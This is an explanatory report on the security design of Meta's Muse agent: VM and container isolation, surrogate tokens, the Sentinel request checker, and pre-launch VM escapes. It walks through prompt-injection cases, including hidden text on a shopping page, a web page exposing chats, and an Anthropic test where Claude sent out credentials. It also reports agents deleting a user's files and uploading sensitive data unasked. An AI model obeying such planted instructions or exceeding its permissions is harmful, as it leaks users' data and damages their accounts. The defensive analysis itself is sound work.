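# Muse's virtual-machine security design and the security problems Meta employees reported before launch

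## What Muse is and why account access makes it risky

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent. Users connect it to services such as email, calendars, shops, payment accounts, health apps and smart-home devices, then tell it in a chat what to do in those accounts. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's launch announcement, lists everyday tasks such as sending an email and booking travel, and longer ones such as selling a car or lowering a bill. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate with other people on the user's behalf, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta called the project Hatch internally, and that name still appears in Muse's code and in employees' posts.

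Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to the Associated Press story *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (ABC News, 2026). It was available through iPhone and Android apps, the website muse.ai and WhatsApp, and Meta promised support for its smart glasses soon. Muse had a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the great majority of users.

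Muse is an agent that uses a separate language model called Muse Spark. A link in Meta's *Introducing Muse* identifies the model's version as 1.3. Meta had released that version six days earlier, and Wang said then, in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), that it helped prepare the way for personal agents. Paul (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, whose code anyone can read, change and run.

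On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them used it daily, most often for shopping, and that the average purchase was over $200. By 9 November, the number of people in the two countries who had set one up had passed 11 million, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Setting up an agent is a looser measure of uptake than using one. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

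That figure doesn't include Europe. Muse launched in the UK on 24 November on iOS, Android, the web and WhatsApp (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). It launched in the European Union on 7 December, for adults on iOS, Android and the web (GeekRadar, 2026, *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access*).

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and gives text back. Someone who asks a chatbot about an internet bill that looks too high gets a draft letter of complaint, and then decides whether to send it. An agent can find the bill, write the letter and send it. The language model may be the same in both cases. The difference lies in the program around the model, which engineers call a harness, and which runs the model in a loop:

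1. The harness gives the model the user's request, some of what it has stored about the user, and a list of tools.
2. The model writes out a call to one of the tools, for example a search of the mailbox for the latest bill.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, here the text of the bill, to what the model reads next.
4. The model writes another call, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs the user's approval.

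A bad sentence from a chatbot does nothing until somebody acts on it. In the loop, no person has to read anything between rounds, so a bad sentence can trigger a payment before anyone sees it.

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), which a Meta vice-president published on launch day, describes Muse's tools as a browser, a command line and a set of connectors. A command line, or shell, controls a computer through typed instructions, and a program with a shell can do most of what the computer can do. A connector links Muse to an outside service such as email. Where Meta offers no connector, Muse can write one, provided the service has an interface for software. Muse can also compile code, schedule work for later and start sub-agents, which are further runs of the model that each take part of a job.

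Muse also has a memory. In an example from Meta's announcement, the agent recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. Memory and scheduling make the agent more useful but harder to supervise. A scheduled job can run while its owner is asleep, and a false entry in memory can distort a task weeks after the conversation or web page it came from. Meta's own staff learned some of this early, when they gave software their inboxes, their calendars and a shell and let it run unattended. Sheasha admits that this "didn't always work out as planned".

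### The computer and the credentials

Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine (VM) in its cloud, where the agent runs programs. A VM is a software-emulated computer with its own operating system, and each user's VM shares a physical server with other users' VMs. Because the VM runs in the cloud, Muse can keep working when the user's phone is off. Many OpenClaw users instead run their agent on their own computer, which also holds their files.

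The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and every other program must go through it to use them. A container isolates programs within one operating system. Those programs can access only their own files and have limited powers, but they share a kernel with everything outside the container, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A VM has its own kernel, so a program that takes over the whole VM still has to get through the virtualisation software to reach the server.

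Muse uses both a virtual machine (VM) and a container for isolation. The agent, its tools and its working files are in a container, which Meta calls the runtime cell, inside the user's VM. The user's credentials are in the same VM but outside the container.

A credential is a password, token or key that gives access to an account. A token is a string of characters that a service issues after a login so that software can reconnect without the password. In many systems, anyone who copies the token can also use the account. Meta says that Muse can use credentials without seeing them, which makes them harder to steal. This does not guarantee that the accounts are safe, because an agent can still send the wrong email from a mailbox without ever seeing its password.

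Email access is particularly risky because many other services send password-reset links by email. Someone who can read a person's incoming mail can often take over accounts that the person never connected to Muse.

### Four sources of harm

An outsider can attack the agent by putting text in a web page, message or file that the AI model wrongly treats as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has to infer from context which parts to follow. Suppose a user asks Muse to compare prices for a pushchair, and one seller's page contains a line, in white letters on a white background, instructing AI assistants to send the user's recent messages through the enquiry form. If the model follows that instruction, the attacker gets the messages without needing a password or any contact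 with the user.

Such an attack on private data requires an agent that can read the data, read text from strangers, and send something out. It is hard to remove any of these abilities from Muse without making it much less useful. An email assistant has to read mail from people the user does not know and reply to some of it. Sheasha writes that any agent of this kind "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads", and that Meta designed the system assuming an attack may be under way. At launch, Meta offered outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

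The agent can also do damage without an attacker. It may misread a request, pick the wrong recipient or delete something its user wanted to keep, all within the permissions the user gave it. Axios cites Summer Yue, a Meta employee, who posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Permissions limit this kind of harm only roughly, because an agent allowed to send email can also send the wrong email. Requiring approval for each message is also flawed, because people who see many requests begin to approve them by reflex. Meta's executives told Axios that they had this in mind.

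Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that it was "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake". Paul reported that employees were still posting about errors during launch week, including an upload of sensitive information without permission. With 2.5 million daily users, a quarter of 10 million, even a fault that affects one in a million would affect two or three people every day. Some of them would be people who don't use Muse but received an email or an invitation from someone who does.

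A malicious user could instead endanger Meta and its other customers. Facebook users supply posts and pictures that Meta's own programs handle, but Muse users get a computer inside Meta's data centres, where they can have programs of their choosing written and run. An attacker can get one through the free tier without paying, and does not need to trick the agent. The attacker would aim for a VM escape, which means breaking out of a virtual machine into the server beneath it, other users' machines or the operator's network.

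Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, quotes an internal post in which Meta executives call hosting agents for end users "a fundamentally different paradigm". Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, puts a VM escape that reaches Meta's production services in its highest risk class and pays $300,000 for it. Meta's engineers were fixing flaws of this type in the weeks before the launch.

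An ordinary VM protects users from one another, but Meta, which runs the server, can technically look inside. Users who worry about a curious employee or a change of company policy therefore depend on Meta's internal rules and controls. Meta says it does not share users' conversations or VM data with its advertising systems. By default, it may use the queries people send to its models, though users can turn that off. Meta has promised a Confidential VM for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds.

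These four sources of harm are worth separating because a defence against one may do nothing against another. Strong isolation of the VM helps against a malicious user, but it does little about the planted line on the seller's page, because the stolen messages leave through a browser that is supposed to reach the internet. Encryption that shuts Meta out would not have saved Summer Yue's files. The sources of harm can also combine. A planted instruction could, in principle, make an innocent person's agent run code to escape the VM.

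The four also don't cover every bug in the software around the agent. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a Mac could capture the token that controls a user's Muse (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). An outsider could carry out this attack without giving the model any text to misread.

### Timeline to December 2026

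- **Early 2026:** Meta employees began using the agent, according to Sheasha.
- **April:** Meta postponed the release in order to make the product more secure, as Shah told Reuters.
- **24 August:** A report now on The Information's *Ai Agent Hatch* page said, from internal documents, that Meta planned to launch Hatch within weeks.
- **27 August:** Meta's infrastructure teams began an urgent effort to harden their systems after a rise in reported VM escapes. The public learned of it only in October.
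- **8 September:** Meta launched Muse in the United States and opened its bug bounty for Muse to everyone. Reuters published its account of employees' complaints the same day.
- **21 September:** Wardle disclosed the flaw in the Mac app. Meta fixed it within a day.
- **Late September:** Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) revealed a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's VM. An outside researcher had reported it through the bug bounty.
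- **5 October:** Koebler, writing for the news site 404 Media, described the VM escapes that Meta had hurried to fix before the launch.
- **24 November:** Muse launched in the UK, where regulators would be watching it carefully, according to Clifton (2026), in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*. On the same day Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats.
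- **7 December:** Muse became available in the European Union. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggested that people there use it to book a ski weekend in the French Alps.

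## Isolating the agent inside its own virtual machine

Meta's design puts two boundaries around the agent. The outer boundary separates a user's virtual machine (VM) from the server, other users' VMs and Meta's internal network. The inner boundary divides the VM into the runtime cell, where the agent works, and the protected side, which holds the credentials and the safety services. Sheasha describes the arrangement as "two isolated security domains on one box".

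The outer boundary mostly protects Meta and its other customers from a user who runs hostile code, while the inner boundary protects a user from their own agent when a planted instruction takes it over or it makes a bad mistake. Since Meta assumes that attackers will sometimes control the agent, the inner boundary has to hold even when every program in the runtime cell is hostile.

### The outer boundary

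Muse's VMs run on KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine), Linux's own virtualisation system. Wilhelm (2021), writing for Google's Project Zero security team, called KVM the de facto standard for Linux-based clouds and noted that almost every large provider outside Microsoft's Azure used it. Many other companies therefore depend on, attack and repair the same boundary that Meta relies on.

KVM uses a processor feature that runs the VM's kernel and programs in a special mode, where they can use only the memory the server has given them. When the VM needs something from outside, such as a write to disk, the processor pauses it and hands control to KVM. KVM handles some of these requests itself and passes the others to a program on the server that imitates disks and network cards. Programs in the VM send their system calls, which are requests to a kernel, to the VM's own kernel and never to the server's.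 To escape the VM, an attacker needs a bug in KVM or in the program that imitates the hardware.

Wilhelm found a bug in KVM's code for AMD processors. To Wilhelm's knowledge, every KVM escape publicly described before then had exploited the program that imitates hardware. A flaw in KVM is worse because KVM is part of the server's kernel, and whoever takes over the kernel controls the whole server.

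The damage from an escape also depends on what the server can reach. Koebler reported that at least one of the flaws Meta fixed just before launch could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive internal databases. According to the abstract of *BpfJailer* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025), a Meta talk to Linux developers, Meta's network is flat, meaning that it has few internal barriers and that untrusted AI programs run in the same space as sensitive ones.

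Meta's answer in that talk was to restrict the program that runs the VM as well. *BpfJailer*, Wisehart's slides for the talk, describes a launcher that restricts itself before turning into the VM program, so the VM never runs without the restrictions. A list sets out which network connections and other resources the program may use. An attacker who escapes the VM through the imitated hardware would therefore control a process that can do very little. The list doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the server's kernel, because that kernel enforces it. The design can also make the system less reliable, since new VMs may not start if BpfJailer is down.

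Neither the talk's abstract nor its slides mention Muse. The slides describe a VM program called crosvm, but XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) reports that Rohan Adwankar found a different one, Cloud Hypervisor, when he examined the Muse assigned to him. The talk is good evidence of what Meta could already do nine months before the launch, but weak evidence of what surrounds a Muse VM.

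XenoSpectrum, citing Meta's technical post, reports that Muse's browser runs in a separate virtualised environment, which the agent reaches through an intermediary service. The agent cannot run arbitrary JavaScript in a web page. Adwankar also saw Muse connect to a different VM when it needed the browser. Giving the browser its own machine is sensible because it runs code from every site it visits. Malicious code that escapes the browser is then on a different machine from the user's files and credentials, although a page can still send misleading text back to the agent.

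### How Meta built the runtime cell

Inside the user's VM, Meta builds the runtime cell with `systemd-nspawn`, a standard Linux tool that starts a container much as if it were a separate computer. The container has its own list of running processes. Sentinel and the credential service are not on that list, so a program in the container cannot send either a command to stop. Sheasha lists five further measures.

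**Root in the runtime cell is an ordinary user outside it.** Root is the administrator account on Linux, and an agent that installs software needs something like it. The agent can be root inside the runtime cell, but the kernel maps that account to an unprivileged one on the protected side, which Meta's post calls the "host". If a hostile program gets through a gap in the container and reaches a file on the host, it has few rights there and cannot open files that only the real administrator may read.

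**The cell has its own filesystem.** Meta gives the cell a complete Linux installation, separate from the disk area that holds more sensitive data. Programs in the cell can delete or replace their own system files, but they have no file path to the protected side's. This prevents the simplest kind of theft, in which an attacker tells the agent to open a password file and read it out. A folder shared by both sides would weaken the separation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into a version of this problem with its own agents. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to work out where the link leads before deciding whether to allow access.

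**The cell has a virtual network interface**, a network card that exists only in software. Programs in the cell send their traffic through it and cannot use the VM's real connection or listen to what the protected side sends. The separate interface also keeps them from posing as local programs to reach services that accept connections only from the machine they run on. The interface forces the cell's traffic through a point where the protected side can check it, and Sentinel decides which traffic may leave.

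**The kernel refuses some system calls.** Linux has several hundred system calls, and each one leads to kernel code that may contain a flaw. Refusing the calls the agent doesn't need leaves an attacker less of that code to target. Sheasha's example is `io_uring`, which lets a program queue file and network operations in memory it shares with the kernel. It is fast, but it has been a frequent source of kernel flaws, and a system-call filter doesn't check the individual operations in the queue.

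**The cell lacks some kernel privileges.** Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, which an operator can withhold individually. Meta withholds `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` and `CAP_NET_ADMIN`. `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` lets a program inspect and change other programs' memory, as a debugger does, and could be used to pull a password out of a running process. `CAP_NET_ADMIN` lets a program change network addresses, routes and firewall rules, which could help it try to get traffic past Sentinel. Even if the container's separate process list failed, a hostile program would still lack the power to read another process's memory.

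The system-call filter is probably the hardest of these measures to make strict. The security guide for gVisor, a rival isolation system created by Google, argues that a filter that suits most programs has to leave most of the kernel exposed. gVisor's developers have a product to promote, but the argument applies well to Muse. An email program needs a small, predictable set of system calls, but Muse has to compile code, run tools it has just written and install software that Meta's engineers have never tested. Meta can therefore refuse only calls that almost nothing needs.

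Outsiders have confirmed that the container exists. Adwankar found `systemd-nspawn` inside a VM, as Meta describes, and a second user later obtained the scripts that launch it. Both findings show how the system is laid out, but not how well the container would withstand a serious attack.

### The shared kernel

A single kernel, that of the user's VM, enforces all these measures. It tracks which account owns each file, which processes each side can see and which system calls to refuse. A program in the cell that exploits a serious flaw in this kernel can change these rules. It could then read the stored credentials or switch off Sentinel without breaching the outer boundary.

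The main trade-off in Meta's design is that one VM with a container in it is cheaper and simpler than two VMs, but relies on the Linux kernel to keep the agent from the user's passwords. Engineers at Microsoft wrote in January 2026 that a VM's boundary is stronger because the processor enforces it. A VM also exposes much less of the server's code to attack by the program inside it than a container exposes of its kernel's code. But the engineers went too far in calling such boundaries "immutable", because KVM and the emulated hardware are software too, and Meta was fixing flaws in this layer until just before the launch.

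A kernel flaw doesn't automatically let an attacker escape a container. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) tested Copy Fail, a Linux flaw with a public working attack, inside a "rootless" container. Root in such a container is only an ordinary user outside it, and Muse's container is set up the same way. The kernel blocked the attempt to gain more privileges. But an earlier post by the same author cited Copy Fail as a reason to give each job its own VM.

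A single successful defence is limited evidence of security. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of systems for running AI-written code, avoids replaying known attacks as its main test because a replay checks one particular attack program, not the class of flaw behind it. Many systems pass only because the attack was written for a different design. The Copy Fail result makes it more believable that Muse's root mapping does something useful, but it is little evidence of how Muse would handle the next kernel flaw.

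A kernel flaw's usefulness depends on the attacker. Someone attacking through a web page would have to make the agent run the right code and then exploit the kernel, and would gain access to one person's accounts. To reach a second person's accounts, the attacker would have to start again or also escape the VM.

A malicious user has nothing to steal on the protected side, because the credentials there are their own. Control of the VM's kernel would still be useful to them, since many attacks on KVM only work from a kernel. To reach Meta's servers, they would have to break out of the runtime cell and then get past KVM. Keeping the VM's kernel up to date therefore helps protect Meta's servers as well as its customers' passwords.

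They are in a good position to do so. According to XenoSpectrum, Adwankar saw a system update replace the whole VM, and the user's storage of about 100 GB then reappeared in the new one. If Meta updates all users' VMs like this, it can install a new kernel without waiting for users to start the update. The next update would also probably remove any changes an attacker had made to the system files, but a malicious file in the user's storage would remain.

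### How the alternatives compare

Meta could have isolated the agent in other ways. Anthropic has used three of them, and its *How we contain Claude across products* describes what went wrong with each.

The cheapest method is to run the agent on the user's own computer, as Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, does. The user then doesn't have to copy files to the cloud. Anthropic first relied on users to approve risky actions, then added a lightweight operating-system sandbox. The sandbox lets the agent read files, but write only in its workspace and use the network only with permission. It starts almost instantly, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

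The weakness is that the agent runs on the same machine as everything else. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped it, because the request came from the user and looked legitimate.

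A light sandbox may not limit network traffic very well either. By default, Anthropic's open-source version checks the name of the site a program requests but not the encrypted traffic that follows. Anthropic's documentation warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to disguise its destination and reach a blocked site.

For people who don't write code, Anthropic chose a full VM on the user's computer. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs code in a VM with its own kernel and can access only the folders the user selects. The credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside the VM, and the VM receives a limited token for each session. If an attacker takes over the kernel in Cowork's VM, the virtualisation software still separates them from the credentials, whereas Muse keeps its credentials inside the VM.

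Running the agent in a VM has caused reliability and monitoring problems for Cowork. At first the agent itself ran inside the VM, so the whole product was unusable if the VM failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and left only the code it executes inside. Companies also complained that their security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing, because the VM that isolated Claude also blocked the monitoring.

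Anthropic uses gVisor to sandbox code that Claude runs on the company's servers. gVisor does much of a kernel's work, answering system calls from the software inside the sandbox and making only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. This gives an attacker far fewer ways to attack the real kernel. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) report that gVisor sandboxes start and stop in milliseconds and that a server can hold more of them than VMs. They ran OpenClaw and two other agents, with web browsers and code execution, in gVisor sandboxes on a rented cloud VM. Muse's runtime cell also sits inside a VM, so Meta could in principle replace the present container with gVisor and keep the VM around it.

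That would strengthen the inner boundary without a second VM, but it would slow programs that make many system calls and require changes to some software. Perot and Chen had to give one set of programs fixed network addresses because the programs' usual way of finding each other didn't work in gVisor. They acknowledge that gVisor is relatively difficult to integrate into existing applications, which is why their demonstration did not put every tool call of one agent in its own sandbox. Muse lets the agent install and write almost anything, so users who don't know what a system call is would keep running into small incompatibilities.

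gVisor is also easier for Anthropic to use than it would be for Muse, because Claude's files in that product disappear at the end of the session and the agent has no permanent workspace. Muse is supposed to keep information about its owner for years.

The strongest alternative would give each user two VMs, one for the agent and one for Sentinel and the credentials. An attacker who took over the agent's kernel would then need a flaw in the virtualisation layer to reach the credentials. Users might pay more but would otherwise notice no difference. Observers found about 7.7 GiB of memory in each Muse VM they examined. A VM for a few safety services could be much smaller, but Meta would have to run and update one for every active user and build a secure channel between it and the agent's VM.

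| Method | What protects the credentials from hostile code | Main cost | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own computer, light sandbox | Rules of the user's operating system, if they cover the credential files | Almost none | Direct use of local files, but the computer must stay on |
| VM on the user's computer, as in Cowork | Virtualisation software | Starting and storing a VM | Needs no technical skill, but security software cannot see inside |
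| Cloud VM with a container, as in Muse | The VM's Linux kernel | One VM for each user | Works when the user's devices are off |
| gVisor inside a cloud VM | gVisor, then the VM's Linux kernel | Slower system calls and integration work | Some programs may not work |
| Two cloud VMs | Virtualisation software | More memory and a channel between the VMs | Much the same as Muse |

Keeping a user's credentials and files in one VM makes it easier for Meta to offer the Confidential VM it has promised, since it can encrypt them together. Cost alone doesn't explain the choice, because Meta already uses another virtual environment for the browser. A central service for everyone's credentials would be worse than keeping each user's in one VM with their files or in a separate VM. It would take the passwords out of the agent's VM, but an attacker who broke into the service could get millions of people's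 passwords at once.

Anthropic's experience is also a reason to avoid adding complicated new parts. The standard tools in its products, including gVisor and the virtualisation software, held up, while Anthropic's own additions failed. This suggests that outsiders examining Muse should look hardest at Sentinel, the credential service and the code that passes messages between the cell and the protected side. But Meta's late discoveries in KVM show that even a widely used component can still have a serious flaw after years of attention.

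### The exported files

In September 2026 Peter James, who writes on the blog of the software product Mouse, asked Muse to archive all the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive, and it did. James (2026) reports in *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem* that the download was about 2.7 GB, or 6.8 GB unpacked, and seemed to contain the whole filesystem of the Linux environment assigned to the session.

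Much of the archive was what an ordinary Linux computer holds. It also contained about 20 internal Meta guides to subjects such as payments and credentials, and roughly 68 folders of Meta's instructions and code for Muse's skills. Two configuration files listed services that Muse didn't yet connect to, including Slack and Dropbox. The archive also held Muse's memory files, 113 records of sub-agents with logs of their work, and SSH keys, which computers use to prove their identity or log in to one another.

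Another folder contained 18 files for building and starting the runtime cell, and these support Meta's account of the container. Other files show that Meta added a smaller sandbox inside the container for video. Muse opens video files with a tool that has no network access and can reach only one input folder and one output folder. Perot and Chen give an example of why this is useful. A malicious video can list a private file on the computer as its subtitles, and an unprotected converter may copy that file into its output.

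Muse's chat output included a claim about a container escape, but James found no proof of it and did not demonstrate an escape himself. A language model's output is poor evidence about the environment it runs in. James also did not establish whether the SSH keys worked or what they gave access to, and he notes that the files were not enough to audit the service or to prove anything about Meta's systems beyond that environment.

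James reported the export through Meta's bug bounty. Meta replied that this was intended.

The reply fits the design for most of the archive. Meta built the runtime cell as the part of the computer that the user and the agent share, and it tells users they can inspect, edit and download the files and memories in their VM. James owned the account, asked for the files and received them in his own Drive. None of this requires a program to cross the inner boundary. The boundary also should not depend on keeping its launch scripts secret. Anthropic published the code of its light sandbox so that outsiders could check it.

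The SSH keys are harder to reconcile with the reply. Meta's central promise about the virtual machine is that the agent never sees real credentials. That promise holds if the keys only identify the container to other programs or open nothing at all. But if one of them opens another machine, Meta put a real credential within the agent's reach, which breaks the promise even though the user was allowed to download the key.

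Sheasha writes that the cell contains a Debian installation, but James found system files from Ubuntu, a version of Linux based on Debian. Meta may have changed the installation after the launch, or its post may have used the name "Debian" loosely. A more worrying possibility is that the archive came from the protected side, where one would also expect to find the scripts that start the container. The rest of the evidence suggests that it did not, since the archive included the workspace and memory that Meta places in the cell, and James does not report finding a store of users' passwords or Sentinel's own files.

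A reply of "intended" doesn't settle whether the launch scripts are spare copies or the files the protected side reads the next time it starts the cell. Changing spare copies would have no effect, but if the protected side reads these files, a hostile program could edit them to weaken its own container. Meta could easily resolve this by stating where the active scripts are and whether the agent can write to them.

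Meta also assumes in its reply that the person asking is the owner. An attacker could plant an instruction telling the agent to send the same archive to the attacker's storage. The container would not prevent this, because the agent is already inside it with the files and is allowed to read them. Anthropic said "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated" about a similar case with Cowork, in which hidden instructions in a file made Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account through a permitted address.

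## Controlling what the agent may do with a user's accounts

Isolation cannot stop an agent from misusing an account the user has connected. To limit such misuse, Meta also keeps real credentials out of the agent's reach and uses Sentinel, a process on the protected side of the user's VM, to check what the agent tries to send out.

### Using a credential without holding it

Many online services let outside software connect through a standard called OAuth. The user signs in on the service's own page and agrees to a list of permissions, and the service issues a token that works only for those permissions. *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) summarises for investors the part of Meta's technical post that covers these tokens. A service called authd keeps the real token on the protected side, while the code in the runtime cell gets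 a surrogate, a fake token that no outside service would accept.

If the agent wants to read the user's Gmail, the request takes this route:

1. The agent's code writes the request and puts the surrogate where the token belongs.
2. The request leaves the runtime cell, and Sentinel checks it.
3. If Sentinel allows the request, software on the protected side replaces the surrogate with the real token as the request leaves the VM.
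4. Google receives an ordinary request with a valid token, and its answer goes back to the agent.

Vellum, which sells a rival assistant, says Sentinel itself makes the replacement. In both accounts, this happens where the agent can't see it. The two sides of the VM communicate through Unix sockets, channels between programs on the same machine. The kernel confirms the sender's identity, so a program in the cell can't pose as one of the safety services.

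An attacker who persuades the agent to print its keys therefore gets only a surrogate, which is useless outside the VM. A thief with a real token could use it from another computer for weeks without the user noticing. With a surrogate, the attacker has to work through the agent inside the VM, where Sentinel sees each request and the user can cut the connection. But the surrogate works as well there as the real token, so the agent can still ask to delete email if the token permits it.

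The software must substitute the real token only in requests to approved destinations. Otherwise, an attacker could plant an instruction that makes the agent send the surrogate to the attacker's site, and the real token would arrive there. Sentinel inspects destinations, which should prevent this. Some services, including some debugging pages, also repeat a request back to the sender. The agent would then receive the real token in the response unless the protected side removed it. Outside researchers could easily test for this.

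Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the protected side must decrypt a request before it can replace anything in it. Decryption also lets Sentinel read what the agent is sending, which Anthropic's light sandbox does not do by default. However, a small set of programs then handles much of the user's traffic in readable form, and a bug in one of them could expose a lot of it.

Many sites don't issue tokens to agents. In *Population Two Arrives*, an article for the bot-detection company Arkose Labs, Gosschalk describes asking Muse to book a flight with United Airlines. Muse replied that United had no interface for software and offered to open a browser and fill in the stored login. It then booked the flight on United's website, which United had not adapted for agents.

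For sites like this, Muse keeps the username and password in its credential store and enters them into the login form when the browser needs them. Meta (2026) says that this also covers passwords people type into Muse's browser, and that the agent will soon be able to use logins from the password manager 1Password. The agent sees the page's accessibility tree, an outline of the text, buttons and fields that browsers produce for screen readers, but not the page's underlying code. Without that limit and the ban on running scripts, one line of script could read the password from the form once the store had filled it in.

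A password gives much broader access than a token. An email provider can refuse to send a message if the token only allows reading, but a password usually gives access to the whole account. At an airline, that may include saved cards, frequent-flyer miles and the page for changing the contact address. Hiding the password from Muse doesn't protect any of these, because after the login the site treats Muse's clicks as the user's.

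Meta also tries to keep some credentials in a user's email from reaching the agent. According to UncoverAlpha, the email connector removes one-time passcodes, password-reset links and direct login links, using fixed rules and a classifier, a model that sorts messages into types. These won't catch everything, since each company words its reset emails differently and a classifier makes mistakes. The filter is also part of the connector, so it may not help a user who signs in to webmail through Muse's browser. It also makes Muse less convenient, because a user whose bank emails a code at login has to fetch the code personally.

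### One-time card numbers

A card number is harder to hide than a password because the shop needs one. Muse uses Link, Stripe's payment wallet, to avoid sharing the user's real number. When Muse buys from a site for the first time, Link issues a number that works only at that merchant, for that amount and for a limited time. Neither the shop nor the agent receives the real number, and the issued number is nearly useless to anyone who later steals the shop's customer records.

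These limits are strong because the payment system enforces them outside the VM. An attacker who took over the VM's kernel, and with it Sentinel, still couldn't spend $800 with a number Link issued for $80.

The number doesn't protect the user from a dishonest merchant, though. If a planted instruction leads Muse to a fake shop and the user approves the purchase, Link will issue a valid number, and the user could lose up to the approved amount. Meta says Link's protections cover damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, but it doesn't mention purchases that the agent got wrong. A free return would fix a mistaken order for shoes, but probably not for a non-refundable ticket.

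Muse can also pay on sites that already have the user's card on file. These purchases don't use the one-time number, and the user's main protection is an approval prompt with the exact details of the purchase. UncoverAlpha reports that Muse shows this prompt at every such checkout.

### How Sentinel decides

The agent can only propose an action, and Sentinel then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. According to *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), an explainer by eesel, which sells AI agents to businesses, the agent needs Sentinel's permission for any action through a connector, such as sending an email, and for any network request that would leave the VM.

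For network requests, Sentinel examines the destination's name, numerical address and port, and the method, path and decoded body of the web request, according to UncoverAlpha. It needs to check the address as well as the name because whoever owns a name can point it at any address, including one inside Meta's network. eesel reports that Sentinel blocks server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a server into contacting an internal address. This matters a great deal at Meta because its internal network has few barriers. The path needs checking too, because a request that seems only to fetch a page can carry stolen text in its URL.

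Sentinel checks whether an existing policy covers the request and asks the user if none does, according to SiliconANGLE. A policy can come from the user, who has allowed Muse to read email, or from Meta, which has decided that some requests are harmless. Connector actions are probably easier to judge than website forms, because an action like "send this text to this address" has one meaning. A form submitted to an airline's website contains whatever fields the airline's programmers chose, and the same kind of request may pick a seat or cancel a trip.

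Sentinel also considers what the program making the request has read. Meta uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, to track each tool the agent starts. A tool starts clean and becomes "tainted" as soon as it reads personal data. Sentinel can allow a low-risk request from a clean tool without asking the user, but a tainted tool's request needs the user's approval. For example, a tool that only looks up the weather in Denver can run without approval. If it had opened the user's mailbox first, the same lookup would need approval, because the request might contain something from the mail.

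Vellum instead writes that a process becomes tainted when it takes in untrusted web content or other third-party data. That rule keeps strangers from steering the agent, whereas tracking personal data keeps secrets from leaking. UncoverAlpha and eesel both describe the personal-data version, and they are more likely to be right, since they agree and Vellum's page is mainly a sales comparison. If they are right, a tool that has read only a hostile web page is not marked as tainted.

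The method may also miss private data that passes through the language model, which reads the mail and writes the commands that start new tools. For example, after the model reads a message about a medical appointment, a planted instruction could make it start a new tool that fetches a web address containing the date and the clinic's name. The new tool has never opened the mailbox, so to catch the leak Sentinel would have to pass the taint on from the agent to the tool, or recognise the private details in the address.

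Microsoft describes a stricter approach, information-flow control, which labels the data instead of the process. Everything the agent derives from a document inherits the document's restrictions, and a result that draws on untrusted text stays untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy engine that doesn't depend on the model's judgement checks the labels, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. This would catch the clinic's name in the address. But labels accumulate. After a morning of reading email and web pages, almost everything in a personal agent's working memory is both private and untrusted, so a strict policy engine would refer nearly every action to a person.

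### The approval prompt

When Sentinel prompts the user, the agent stops. According to eesel, the prompt appears in the Muse app's own interface, outside the chat, and the user's answer goes straight back to Sentinel. The model doesn't write the prompt or relay the answer.

If the model carried the request for consent and the user's reply, a planted instruction could corrupt both. It could make the model ask "Shall I check the later flights?" and then report the user's "yes" as consent to a payment. Or it could make the model report a "yes" without asking. With a separate channel, an attacker can't forge consent even with full control of the model.

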